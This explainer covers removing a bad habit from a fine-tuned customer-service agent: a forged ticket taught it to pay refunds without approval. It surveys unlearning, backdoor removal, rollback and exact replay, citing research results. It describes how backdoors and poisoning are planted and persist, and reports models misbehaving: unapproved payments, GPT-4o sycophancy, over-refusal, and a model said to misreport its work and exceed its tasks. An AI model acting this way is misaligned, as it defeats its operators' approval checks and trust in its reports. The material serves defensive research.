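Refusals gain more probability than requests for approval, only because they were already more likely. If this continues, the agent will stop making unapproved payments but will also start refusing customers money they are owed.

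Chapagain and colleagues call the effect trigger shifting, and one of their results seems to show it. They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, in a Llama 2 model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. After NPO, the trigger flipped only 6% of the relevant reviews to the attacker's label. But the model correctly classified only 67% of all reviews containing the trigger, compared with 79% for a model retrained on clean data. Since there are only two labels, most of the errors must have been reviews wrongly given the other label. The 67% is an average of three runs that differed widely.

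Training on corrected examples avoids this problem because it specifies the right action. The engineer takes the contexts from the bad transcripts, replaces each unapproved payment with a request to the manager, and fine-tunes again. This is a correction, as defined for memory records, so the resulting model can differ from one that never saw the forged ticket. After hundreds of such examples, the agent may ask for approval even before sending a tracking number. It may also keep making unapproved payments in situations the new examples don't cover.

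### Editing a single fact

If the bad lesson is one sentence, such as "refunds under $500 need no approval", the engineer could try to change just that association. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, give the calculation as attackers use it to plant a backdoor, but the same calculation could replace a false fact with a true one. A layer of the model multiplies an input vector *k*, called a key, by a weight matrix **W** to get an output vector. The editor looks for a change **Δ** that minimises

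‖(**W** + **Δ**)**K** − **V**‖²

where **K** holds the keys for the fact and **V** the outputs that would produce the new answer. For a single key *k* and desired output *v*, the smallest change that fits exactly is

**Δ** = (*v* − **W***k*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

For a different prompt with key *k*′, the edit changes the output by (*v* − **W***k*) multiplied by *k*ᵀ*k*′/(*k*ᵀ*k*), so the effect depends on how much the two keys overlap. If they are at right angles, the output does not change.

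This explains how an edit can change a fact but not its implications. Asked "Do refunds under $500 need approval?", the edited model answers yes. When a customer writes "Please send back my $90", the layer may receive a nearly unrelated key, and the agent pays without approval, as before. The second case follows logically from the first, but the edit carries over only to the extent that their keys overlap. Contraction in belief revision, by contrast, has to respect such logical links. Overlap can also cause damage, because the edit changes the output for unrelated prompts with similar keys.

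Ordinary unlearning has a related weakness. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, found that its success depends heavily on the form of the training samples and often doesn't carry over to other expressions of the same knowledge. But Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, found that NPO and another leading method still worked when the forget set was incomplete or rewritten, as long as the core meaning survived. The two findings may be compatible, because rewording a training text is a smaller change than asking for the same knowledge in a different kind of task. For the shop, going from stating a refund policy to calling a payment tool is a large change, so the engineer should unlearn from transcripts of the action itself and not only from statements of the rule.

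### Eight methods against fully known poison

Poisoning is a demanding test of unlearning because the attacker wants to change what the model does, not have it memorise a text. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the word "unlearning", makes this point and relies on experiments by Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They gave each unlearning method the complete list of poisoned examples, so a failure couldn't be due to missed poison. They used four kinds:

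| Poison | Intended effect | Sign of successful removal |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, in images | The model mislabels a few chosen pictures | It labels them as a retrained model would |
| Backdoor, in text | The model gives the attacker's answer on reviews with a trigger word, such as "Disney" | The trigger stops working |
| Indiscriminate, in images | The model becomes less accurate on everything | Accuracy returns to the level of a retrained model |
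| Gaussian, in both | Random noise leaves a trace in the weights but hardly affects behaviour | A statistical test finds no trace |

The image model was ResNet-18, trained on 50,000 small pictures. The language model was GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews. In the main tests, 1.5% of the training data was poisoned.

Four of the eight methods train only on the remaining clean data. One continues training the whole model, another does the same with added noise, a third continues training just the last layers, and the fourth retrains the last layers from scratch. The other four methods are gradient ascent; NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent with training on clean data; SCRUB, which trains a student model guided by a teacher model; and Selective Synaptic Dampening, which Goel and colleagues also tested. Each method could use up to 10% of the computation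 of the original training or fine-tuning, a limit that Pawelczyk and colleagues consider generous.

No method matched retraining across the tests. The results for the indiscriminate attack, with 1,250 poisoned images, show how far apart the methods were:

| Model | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, before unlearning | 69.6% |
| Continued training on clean data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 84.2% |
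| Continued training of the last layers | 63.8% |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, NegGrad+ | 10.0% |
| Whole model retrained without the poison | 89.2% |

Continued training closed 87% of the gap to the retrained model, while gradient ascent reduced the model to random guessing among ten classes. The table also contradicts the claim in the paper's text that SCRUB completely failed against this attack.

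A method's success against one attack was a poor predictor of its success against another. Continued training usually failed against the targeted and Gaussian poison. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of both in the image model, but much less in GPT-2. Retraining the last layers weakened the Gaussian trace in a GPT-2 that chose between two labels, but failed to remove the backdoor from a GPT-2 that wrote its answer as text. More steps of noisy training generally improved the unlearning, but lowered GPT-2's accuracy by 10%.

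Standard checks missed these failures. A membership inference test guesses whether an example was in the training data, typically by checking whether the model's loss on it is unusually low. By this test, most of the methods seemed to have worked. The Gaussian poison gave a more sensitive one. For each poisoned example, the researchers know the noise ξ they added and its standard deviation ε, and they compute

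*I* = ⟨*g*, ξ⟩ / (ε‖*g*‖)

where *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the original, clean input. In a model that never saw the noise, *g* and ξ are independent and the scores average out to zero. In the poisoned model they are positive on average. With this test, the researchers found traces of the poison after every method. Both tests look for traces of the data, so they are closer to secrecy than to behaviour.

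### Why more training on clean data can miss the poison

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two causes. One is that removing poison requires a larger change in the weights than removing the same number of random clean examples, so a method with a small budget may stop too early. They checked this with logistic regression on features from the image model, where the loss has a single minimum and they could measure the distance between the two solutions directly.

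The other cause they suggest is that poison moves the weights in directions that clean examples barely affect. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*. The loss on the clean data is (*a* − 1)², which doesn't involve *b*, and the poison has moved *b* from 0 to 3. The gradient on the clean data is (2(*a* − 1), 0), so *b* stays at 3 however long the engineer trains on clean data. To change *b*, she needs examples whose loss depends on it, such as the poisoned ones.

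In a linear regression test, training on clean data moved the weights in a direction nearly at right angles to the change that would have removed the poison. Neither explanation has the same support in a deep network. The second explanation is also incomplete, because gradient ascent trains on the poisoned examples and still failed on GPT-2.

The second explanation gives the shop a reason not to rely only on fine-tuning with next month's good transcripts. If these contain few small refunds, the habit may remain. Corrected refund transcripts address it directly.

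### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

*SoK (2025)*, a survey of unlearning for language models, concludes that methods based on gradient ascent often suppress knowledge instead of erasing it. Deeb and Roger designed a test to distinguish suppression from erasure, and their results suggest that it matters when the model learned the facts.

The test uses facts where knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others. Deeb and Roger split each set into five parts of 157 facts, ran unlearning on all five, then retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. Retraining on four parts can't teach the model the facts in the fifth, but it can undo a general tendency to suppress them. If accuracy on the fifth part returns, those facts were still in the weights. The recovery rate is this accuracy divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

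The experiments mainly used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and tested three methods: gradient difference, training on random incorrect answers, and RMU, which disturbs the model's internal activations on the forget set. Three of the datasets covered knowledge from pretraining, such as the years of major events in the 20th century. Recovery rates on those datasets were above 88%, so the methods had hidden most of the information without removing it.

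Deeb and Roger had fine-tuned the model on the fourth dataset, which contained random birth years for invented people. After gradient difference or training on incorrect answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. That is close to guessing, since a model that had never seen the birth years answered up to 31.2% of questions correctly after the same retraining. After RMU, the recovery rate remained high.

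This result replaced an earlier one. In the first version of the dataset, some names had several birthdays, and the facts seemed recoverable after unlearning. Deeb and Roger fixed the error, reran the tests and reached the opposite conclusion for this dataset.

They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Alternatively, the model may store each birthday separately because random birthdays have no connection to anything else. Unlearning might then remove them more thoroughly, or retraining on some might fail to bring back others that are still there. However, the exact year of a historical event also seems fairly isolated, and those years were recoverable. The model may also have seen the same event in many different texts during pretraining, whereas it saw the birthdays only in fine-tuning. The experiment used only one fine-tuned dataset, so it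 can't distinguish between these explanations.

Deeb and Roger also showed that fine-tuned facts can survive unlearning. They taught the model the birthdays by fine-tuning only the first half of its layers, then ran gradient difference on only the second half. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, but retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. An engineer who restricts unlearning to a few layers to save computation could therefore suppress what the model learned without removing it.

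These results all measure secrecy, or whether someone can get the facts back out. They suggest that a lesson from a recent fine-tuning run may be easier to remove than one from pretraining. But in the poisoning experiments, GPT-2 had also learned its backdoor during fine-tuning, and none of the methods removed it.

The way a model learned something may matter as much as when. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on the same invented biographies written in different ways and then tried to unlearn some of the facts. They used gradient ascent and a method called task vectors. The latter trains a copy of the model until it has overlearned the forget set, then moves the original weights the opposite way:

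θ_new = θ − α(θ_overlearned − θ)

Facts were harder to unlearn if the model had seen them in three wordings instead of one. Unlearning worked better when the model had seen several wordings of the facts to keep, whether or not it had also seen several wordings of the facts to forget. Unlearning was much harder when one passage mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, though putting each fact in its own sentence helped.

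The shop's transcripts have the features that make unlearning harder. Dozens of customers asked for refunds in their own words, so the habit appears in many forms. Each transcript also mixes the unapproved payment with things the agent should keep doing, such as checking the order number and apologising for the delay. The engineer could restrict the forget set to the turns in which the agent decides to pay, but the model learned those turns together with the rest. For future fine-tuning, the company could put payment decisions in separate training examples, which should make them easier to unlearn.

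### Removing backdoors

When the engineer knows the trigger, she can train the model to ignore it. TICU, a method from Chapagain and colleagues, uses pairs of inputs that are identical except for the trigger. It trains the model to give both inputs the same probabilities and similar internal representations. It also trains on clean data and penalises large changes to the weights. In the shop, a pair could be a request for $90 and the same request for $900, since the agent should ask for approval in both cases.

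The team tested TICU on 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, including three language models with about 7 billion parameters. Their main measure was the gap from a retrained model's accuracy on inputs with the trigger, and TICU had the smallest gap in 30 combinations. In the film-review case where NPO left a gap of 12.1 percentage points, TICU left 0.4. But when the trigger was an unusual sentence structure in news articles, Mistral 7B had a gap of 31.7 points with TICU and 32.6 with the best alternative. So approximate methods can also fall far short of retraining on models about twenty times the size of GPT-2.

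These tests covered text classification and relied on clustering to find the suspicious examples, so some failures may be due to missed poison. *RapidUn (2025)* also compares unlearning in language models with retraining on clean data, but it gives the unlearning methods only about 40 of the 799 poisoned examples, so it doesn't repeat the test with fully known poison on a newer model.

An attacker may also have planted a trigger that nobody knows about. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that removing one backdoor can disable others. They tested six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors, each triggered by three rare words. Depending on the trigger, the model switched to French or German, took a positive or negative tone, wrote in upper or lower case, or said its name was Bob or Alice.

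Twenty steps of continued training on ordinary web text were enough to remove a backdoor when its trigger was inserted into 1% of the samples and the normal continuation was left in place. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors active, which fits the idea that clean data doesn't push the weights in the direction that would remove them.

On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also disabled the French one, as did removing either of the two that changed letter case. Removing the Bob backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The backdoors that produced a fixed sentence were the most persistent and mostly survived the removal of the others. Removing a backdoor could also affect others from a different stage of training. In a model whose French and German triggers dated from pretraining, removing either one disabled both and also affected the lower-case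 backdoor added later.

The researchers compared how removing different backdoors changed the model's internal activations. The more closely the changes from removing one backdoor matched those needed to remove another, the less often the second backdoor still worked. This effect had a threshold, so a backdoor could keep working almost perfectly for several steps and then fail abruptly. A lack of early improvement therefore doesn't show that the training is useless. Engineers can't compute this similarity for an unknown backdoor, because they would need an example of that backdoor's removal.

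Bouger and colleagues suggest planting harmless backdoors and then removing them, in the hope that the attacker's backdoors disappear too. The main doubt is that the model may have learned only to ignore three strange words in a row, since all their triggers had that form. That wouldn't help against a trigger that looks like an ordinary refund request.

Rachapudi and colleagues use a similar idea in BackFlush. They first train the suspect model on ordinary training data plus extra harmless data, such as science questions. Then they make the model unlearn the science questions by turning its internal representations of them in the opposite direction. On three models, the attack success rate fell from over 93% to below 1%. Locphylax, an earlier method that plants artificial triggers and removes them, left success rates of 13% to 27% in the same comparison.

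The results for behaviour are striking, but the reporting is uneven. The text describes Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion parameters, while the results table lists versions with 8 and 7 billion. The step that detects a backdoor also needs a clean model for comparison, although the method is meant to work without prior knowledge of the attack. The paper's comparison with gradient ascent is still useful. When the team used gradient ascent to unlearn the science questions instead, the attacks still mostly disappeared, but so did the watermark, a harmless hidden response that identifies the model's owner. Gradient ascent also raised Mistral's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 5.7 to 10.5 on simple stories, while the gentler method raised it to 6.4.

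The models in all these experiments are much smaller than those behind leading agents in 2026. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, which tests eleven unlearning methods on artifacts including backdoors, reports that methods developed on small models also apply to large production-grade ones. But this finding doesn't show how well the methods would remove a habit from an agent that plans and calls tools.

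### Broad habits from narrow examples

Bouger and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it broadly misaligned, meaning that it behaves badly well outside that task. The shop's transcripts show unapproved refunds, but the model may have learned something more general, which the shop would also have to remove. For example, it may have learned that a message claiming to come from head office overrides the rules, or that pleasing the customer matters more than following procedure.

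*Position* uses the term "derived capability" for an effect that goes beyond reproducing the training examples. Retraining without the transcripts would remove both the broad effect and the narrow one, since both came from the same data. An approximate method may not remove both. Gradient ascent, for example, could make the recorded refunds very unlikely but leave the general attitude in place. Training against one behaviour sometimes weakens others, as the transfer between backdoors shows, but it can also leave them intact, as it did with the fixed sentences.

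An engineer who tests only refunds would miss what remains of the bad lesson in other tasks, so she should also check whether the agent skips approvals for discounts, address changes and replacement orders. She should compare the results with those of the checkpoint from before the month-end fine-tuning, because the model may already have been skipping some of these approvals.

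## Rolling back to a checkpoint or unlearning

If the shop notices the refund habit a few days after the month-end fine-tuning, it can restore the previous checkpoint and lose very little. But if the forged ticket arrived in March and nobody notices the habit until July, the shop will have fine-tuned the agent at the end of March, April, May and June, each time starting from the previous month's weights. The last clean checkpoint is from the end of February, before the agent learned to use a new courier's return system, a skill the shop wants to keep.

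The engineer can choose between five repairs:

| Repair | Good learning lost | Computation | What the shop must have kept | Certainty that the habit is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore February's checkpoint | Everything since February | Almost none | The checkpoint and a date for the first bad example | High, if the date is right |
| Restore it and repeat the later training without the bad examples | Little | Up to four training runs | The checkpoint, all later training data and, for an exact result, a log of the training | High, if the list of bad examples is complete |
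| Unlearn in the current weights | Uncertain, because the method may damage other skills | Small | The bad examples | Low without further tests |
| Use an earlier checkpoint to estimate the effect of the bad examples, then subtract it | Some | Small | The checkpoint and the bad examples | Low without further tests |
| Remove a component trained on the bad examples | Whatever else that component learned | None, or part of a run | Separate components, planned before training | High, if no other component saw bad examples |

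An engineer needs only a date to restore a checkpoint, but for the other repairs she has to know, at least roughly, which examples caused the habit. Even retraining can fail if she misses some of them, as with the white-patch attack.

### Repeating the training from a log

Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, built a system that repeats a training run without chosen examples and reaches exactly the weights of a specified reference run. Engineers have to install it before the training starts. It then works as follows:

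1. During training, the software logs every microbatch, a small group of examples that the processor handles together. The log records the random seed, the learning rate and the number of the weight update to which the microbatch contributes. A second file lists the examples in order.
2. To remove examples, the software finds the first update that any of them affected. It loads the latest checkpoint from before that update, called the eligible checkpoint.
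3. It repeats the training from there with the recorded settings. In place of each removed example, it inserts a dummy text with a weight of zero, so the slot adds nothing to the loss.

The software never reads the removed texts during the replay, so the engineer can delete them from the training data first.

The checkpoint has to include the optimizer state as well as the weights. AdamW, the optimizer in these tests, computes each update from running averages of past gradients. With a common setting, the average keeps 90% of its old value at every step, so a bad example's gradient still has about 35% of its original share ten steps later (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If an engineer restored clean weights but kept the newer optimizer state, the bad examples would still affect the first updates of the new training. AdamW can also change the weights when the gradient is zero, so the software skips an update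 if all its examples have been removed.

Abdullah X compared each replay with a separate reference run that started from the same checkpoint and also gave the removed examples zero weight. The largest test used the language model Pythia 2.8B and removed a random 5% of the training examples. All 2,775,208,960 parameters matched bit for bit, as did the optimizer state. The replay was also exact for a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and for Llama 3.2 1B.

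All these runs used a single graphics processor. The paper doesn't test training on several processors, which adds sources of variation such as the order in which they combine their results. The replay and the reference run also share most of their code, so a bug there could affect both without showing up in the comparison.

The results concern the model's state and don't show that its behaviour changed. In the Llama test, scores on the 400 removed examples were almost the same before and after the replay. Abdullah X points out that nobody had measured how well the model had learned these examples in the first place. The peak learning rate was only 10⁻⁷, so it may have learned little from them.

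For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the log took up 4.1 megabytes including the list of examples, while one checkpoint took up 11.1 gigabytes. Total storage therefore depends mainly on how many checkpoints the shop keeps.

### Three different runs without the same data

The phrase "training without the data" doesn't identify a single run. Take a model with one weight θ, which starts at 0 and reads examples in batches of two. After each batch, θ moves by half the average of (*z* − θ) over the examples *z* in the batch. The original batches are [2, 8] and [4, 0], and 8 is the bad example. The engineer can leave it out in three ways:

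| Way of leaving out the 8 | Batches | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its slot and count it as zero | [2, –], [4, 0] | 1.25 |
| Remove it and average over what remains | [2], [4, 0] | 1.50 |
| Fill the gap by moving later examples forward | [2, 4], [0] | 0.75 |

All three runs use the same examples, 2, 4 and 0. In the first run, the software still counts the empty slot and divides by two, so the 2 has half the effect it has in the second. In the third, the 2 and the 4 share a batch, and the 0 is alone in another.

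Abdullah X tried all three on the 160-million-parameter model. His software adds up the losses in a batch instead of averaging them, so removing one example doesn't change the weight of the others. But only the run that kept the slots matched the reference. Removing an example changes the shape of the batch and therefore the exact arithmetic, and filling the gaps changes the whole order of training.

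Any of these runs would do for the shop, because none of them trains on the forged refund rule. They differ as two ordinary training runs with different random seeds do. An exact match is more useful as a check on the procedure, since a second engineer can repeat the replay and confirm the numbers.

### How much training a replay repeats

The cost of a replay depends on the position of the first bad example, because everything after it has to run again. Suppose a training run has *T* positions, and *m* of them, chosen at random, contain bad examples. These divide the *T* − *m* good positions into *m* + 1 stretches: one before the first bad example, one after the last, and the rest in between. Since the positions are random, all stretches have the same average length, (*T* − *m*)/(*m* + 1). The first bad example therefore sits on average at position

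(*T* − *m*)/(*m* + 1) + 1 = (*T* + 1)/(*m* + 1)

Only the stretch before it can stay. For a long run, that is about 1/(*m* + 1) of the training, so the expected share to replay is about

*m*/(*m* + 1)

Removing one bad example requires replaying 50% of the training run on average, and removing twenty requires replaying 95.2%. With 1,013 bad examples, as in the large Pythia test, this rises to 99.9%. The replay in that test took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training.

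These figures assume that there is a checkpoint just before the first bad example and that the model sees each example once. If the shop saves checkpoints less often, the replay has to start earlier. If the model goes through the data five times, a single bad example first appears in the first pass, so the expected share of training to replay rises from 50% to 90%.

The amount of training that must be replayed can depend more on where the bad examples appear in the run than on how many there are. In the smaller Pythia model, removing 20 examples from the start of the run required a full replay, while removing 203 from near the end required only 41% of one.

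Suppose the shop's March run had 50,000 examples, of which 100 contained unapproved refunds, and the model saw each example once. If the software shuffled the examples, the first bad one would come, on average, at about position 495, so the engineer would have to replay about 99% of the run. If all 2,000 refund examples came last and the software saved a checkpoint just before them, she would have to replay only those 2,000, or 4% of the run.

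Sorting by date would help much less, because the forged ticket arrived early in the month. But if the shop sorts by task and trains the model on refunds last, the model may get worse at what it learned before. The shop would also have to choose the order before knowing which task would cause trouble.

By July, the difference has mostly disappeared. The April, May and June runs all started from weights that contained the habit, so the engineer has to repeat them in full. If each month's run had 50,000 examples, she replays 76% of the four months' training if the refunds were at the end of the March run, and almost 100% if the data was shuffled. She also has to search the later transcripts for unapproved refunds that the affected agent itself made.

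### Training in parts that the engineer can remove

The shop can avoid long replays by setting up the original training to keep the effects of different examples separate. SISA, a method that Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' outputs. As *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) explains, SISA divides each shard into slices and saves a checkpoint after adding each slice. To remove an example, the engineer retrains only the model for its shard, starting from the checkpoint saved just before the example's slice was added.

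This works well for one bad example but not for many scattered ones. With *S* shards of equal size and *m* bad examples spread among them at random, the expected share of shards that contain at least one is about 1 − (1 − 1/*S*)ᵐ. With 20 shards, one bad example affects 5% of them, 20 bad examples affect 64% on average, and 100 affect more than 99%. The shop would do better to put all refund transcripts in one shard.

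Running 20 models for every request also takes a lot of compute. Image classifiers can be combined by majority vote on a label, but agents write text and tool calls, and the harness can't average three different plans.

The 2024 paper proposes S3T, which needs less retraining. It assumes that the data to remove comes from fine-tuning, not pretraining. Within each shard, S3T trains one layer at a time and leaves the others fixed. It trains the top layer on slice 1, the next layer down on slices 1 and 2, the one below that on slices 1 to 3, and so on. If slice 3 contains a bad example, the engineer switches off the third layer and those trained after it. The top two layers stay in use without retraining because they were not trained on slice 3.

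A bad example in slice 1 would affect every layer. S3T therefore considers different orders of the slices, since a slice that comes first in one order may come last in another. The shop could put its least trusted data in the last slice.

A simpler design would give each month its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers train while the main model stays fixed. The engineer could then remove March's adapter in minutes. But if the shop trained April's adapter with March's in place, it is adjusted to the outputs of an agent that skips approvals, and she has to retrain it. Training each adapter separately on the original model avoids this, but April's adapter then can't build on what the agent learned in March.

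In both designs, removing a component also removes the good lessons in it. If one adapter was trained on all the refund transcripts, removing it makes the agent forget how to handle refunds properly too, until the engineer retrains the adapter on clean examples. Abdullah X also mentions putting selected examples into the context instead of fine-tuning on them. The examples never enter the weights, so they are much easier to delete.

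### Why unlearning depends on the order of training

Most agents already in use have no such components, and their owners may not have kept a log. Unlearning in the current weights is attractive because it seems to need neither, but the right correction depends on when the model saw the bad examples, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

The one-weight model from the discussion of unlearning, in which each example moves θ halfway towards its value, shows why. It again sees a bad 8 and two good 2s, and without the 8, θ ends at 1.5 in either order:

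| | Bad example first | Bad example last |
|---|---|---|
| Final weight | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| Correction needed | −1 | −3.25 |
| Gradient on the bad example | −5.5 | −3.25 |
| Step size that gives the right correction | 0.18 | 1 |

A step of gradient ascent changes θ by the step size times the gradient. When the bad example came first, the model needs a smaller correction but has a larger gradient than when it came later. No single step size is right for both orders, and someone who sees only the final weight and the bad example can't know which step size to use.

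*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) establishes a general version of this problem, with theory and experiments, for models trained in several stages and unlearning methods that use only gradients from the forget set, such as plain gradient ascent. The result of unlearning depends on the order of the stages, so no method that ignores this order can match retraining in every case. The order also affects what replaces the unlearned output, which may be a paraphrase of the same statement or a different idea. For the shop, a paraphrase would mean that the agent still skips the approval but explains it in other words.

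An agent that the shop fine-tunes every month has this kind of history. Unlearning may still work on it, but the engineer can't rely on a setting that worked in January and has to test the result each time.

### Subtracting the lesson with Model State Arithmetic

An earlier checkpoint can supply some of the missing history. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, propose Model State Arithmetic (MSA), which uses a checkpoint from before the bad examples to estimate their effect. The engineer fine-tunes a copy of this checkpoint, θ₀, on the forget set alone and gets θ₁. The difference θ₁ − θ₀ is the forget vector. She can also fine-tune θ₀ on a similar number of good examples to get θ₂. The corrected weights are

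θ_new = θ − α(θ₁ − θ₀) + β(θ₂ − θ₀)

where θ is the current model, and α and β set the strength of the two corrections. The task vectors that Wu and colleagues tested are similar, but they start from the current model. Rezaei and colleagues suspect that this gives a less precise estimate, because the current model has already learned the bad examples.

In the one-weight model, suppose θ₀ = 0 and the bad example came first. Fine-tuning θ₀ on the 8 gives 4, so the forget vector is 4. The correct change is −1, so α should be 0.25. If the bad example came last and the engineer has the checkpoint from just before it, the forget vector is 3.25 and α = 1 gives the exact answer. In a real model, later training has weakened some effects of the bad examples and strengthened others, so no single value of α is right for every weight. Rezaei and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that did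 best on a small set of test questions.

MSA's compute grows with the number of bad examples, not with the size of the whole training set. Rewind-to-Delete, an earlier method that Rezaei and colleagues discuss, restores a checkpoint and trains it on the data to keep. It comes with certified guarantees, but its compute grows with the amount of data to keep.

The test closest to the shop's problem is RESTOR, which trains a model on false statements about well-known people and things. The researchers then measure how many of 1,051 questions it answers correctly. This concerns influence on the model's answers, not secrecy:

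| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| After training on the false statements | 44.3% | 37.6% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 21.3% |
| Negative preference optimization | 48.5% | 34.7% |
| SatImp, the best competing method | 49.2% | 40.3% |
| MSA with a distant checkpoint | 59.4% | 45.7% |
| MSA with the checkpoint just before the false statements | 64.0% | 47.8% |
| Never trained on the false statements | 64.8% | 49.8% |

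The figures for the nearest checkpoint make this unlearning method look better than it is. After that checkpoint, the models were trained only on the false statements, so the checkpoint is already the ideal model. Fine-tuning it on the forget set nearly repeats the training that produced the faulty model, so subtracting the resulting change in weights from the faulty model nearly recovers the checkpoint. An engineer in this position could simply restore the checkpoint and lose nothing.

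The distant checkpoints are a more serious test. For OLMo, the researchers used one from after 500 billion training tokens, about 3.5 trillion tokens before the model saw the false statements. MSA still recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that misinformation changes the weights in a distinctive way, which makes its effect easier to subtract.

Their other tests used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and mainly measured whether the model could still state the facts it should forget. With the nearest checkpoint, OLMo no longer gave the true answer to 84% of the questions about the authors it should forget. It answered 82% of the questions about the other authors correctly, down from 94% before. With the most distant checkpoint, it answered only 64% of those correctly, so using an old checkpoint can make the agent lose much of what it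 should keep.

RMU, a competing method, did better on both counts, with 92% forgotten and 94% kept. But it often refused to answer, so only 8% of its responses matched those of a model that had never seen the forgotten authors, compared with 42% for MSA. Similarly, an agent could stop paying refunds without approval by refusing every refund. The 42% may understate how well MSA worked, since the authors are invented and two models that never read about them could guess differently.

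To imitate an agent that keeps learning, the researchers also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of web text. With a checkpoint from before TOFU, the model no longer gave the true answer to 83% of the questions it was meant to forget, the same share as a model that had never seen them. The share was 73% with a checkpoint from after TOFU, which was closer to the end of training but already contained the facts to be removed.

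### When learning and unlearning alternate

The shop may have to remove a bad lesson more than once. In *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025) tested what happens when a model learns and unlearns tasks in turn. Their models were image classifiers, and each task was to tell ten kinds of image apart, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. They adapted six existing unlearning methods to this setting, using a small store of old examples to protect earlier tasks.

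In one sequence, the researchers tracked the model's accuracy on a single task. When they unlearned a different task, accuracy on the tracked task dropped sharply with all six methods, then partly recovered as the model learned something new. Later they unlearned the tracked task itself and deleted its stored examples. Accuracy on it rose again under five of the methods when the model learned further tasks, but under the sixth, SCRUB, the whole model had already collapsed.

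Adhikari and colleagues attribute the return to similarities between tasks. The shop's agent could relearn its habit this way from transcripts about discounts, even if none mentions a refund.

The researchers call the damage to other tasks spill and measure it by how much their accuracy changes at each unlearning step. Relapse is the difference between a task's accuracy just after unlearning and at the end of the sequence. On one set of images, CIFAR-100, they found:

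| Method | Accuracy on kept tasks | Accuracy on unlearned tasks | Spill | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 66.6% | 44.9% | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| BadTeacher | 61.8% | 14.6% | 14.6 | 23.6 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 43.3% | 10.0% | 30.0 | 5.8 |
| SCRUB | 29.5% | 10.1% | 28.0 | 0.5 |
| UnCLe | 62.7% | 10.0% | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The relapse score is hard to interpret because it counts both rises and falls in accuracy. BadTeacher's score is 23.6 points, but its unlearned tasks ended at an average accuracy of 14.6%, so they can't have risen by that much on average. Much of the score must come from accuracy that kept falling after the unlearning step.

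UnCLe, the researchers' own method, uses a hypernetwork, which generates another network's weights from a short code for each task. To unlearn a task, UnCLe trains the hypernetwork to produce random noise for that task's code and the same weights as before for all the others. This needs no old data. Removing old tasks also left more room for new ones. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the kept tasks was 62.7% with unlearning and 60.5% without it.

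Another method, CLPU, trains a separate network for each task and unlearns a task by deleting its network. The unlearning is exact and can't affect other tasks, but the system grows with every task, and training on one task can't improve performance on another.

These results may not carry over well to agents. UnCLe requires a task label for each example and can't unlearn part of a task. The refund habit is part of the larger task of answering customers, and no label separates it from the rest. The study also didn't include any language models. Still, the damage from repeated unlearning is a reason for the shop to keep its clean checkpoints and training data even after a repair seems to have worked.

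### A rollback and a cancelled release at OpenAI

The best-documented rollback of a widely used model is OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday, 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the updated model was too eager to please, validating users' doubts and urging impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

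The system prompt change was suppression, since it left the weights unchanged. It took effect faster than the rollback and gave OpenAI more time. The rollback then removed the faulty weights from service, but users probably also lost some of the improvements the update was meant to bring, such as better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the case, says the company was still testing new fixes after the rollback.

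OpenAI had no forget set to unlearn. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked useful alone together weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. One of them was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The shop's agent learned from customer ratings in a similar way. OpenAI restored the old version before investigating the cause, which only a rollback allows. Rolling back also had little downside, because the update had been in full use for only three days.

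In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites The New York Times as reporting that OpenAI scrapped the release.

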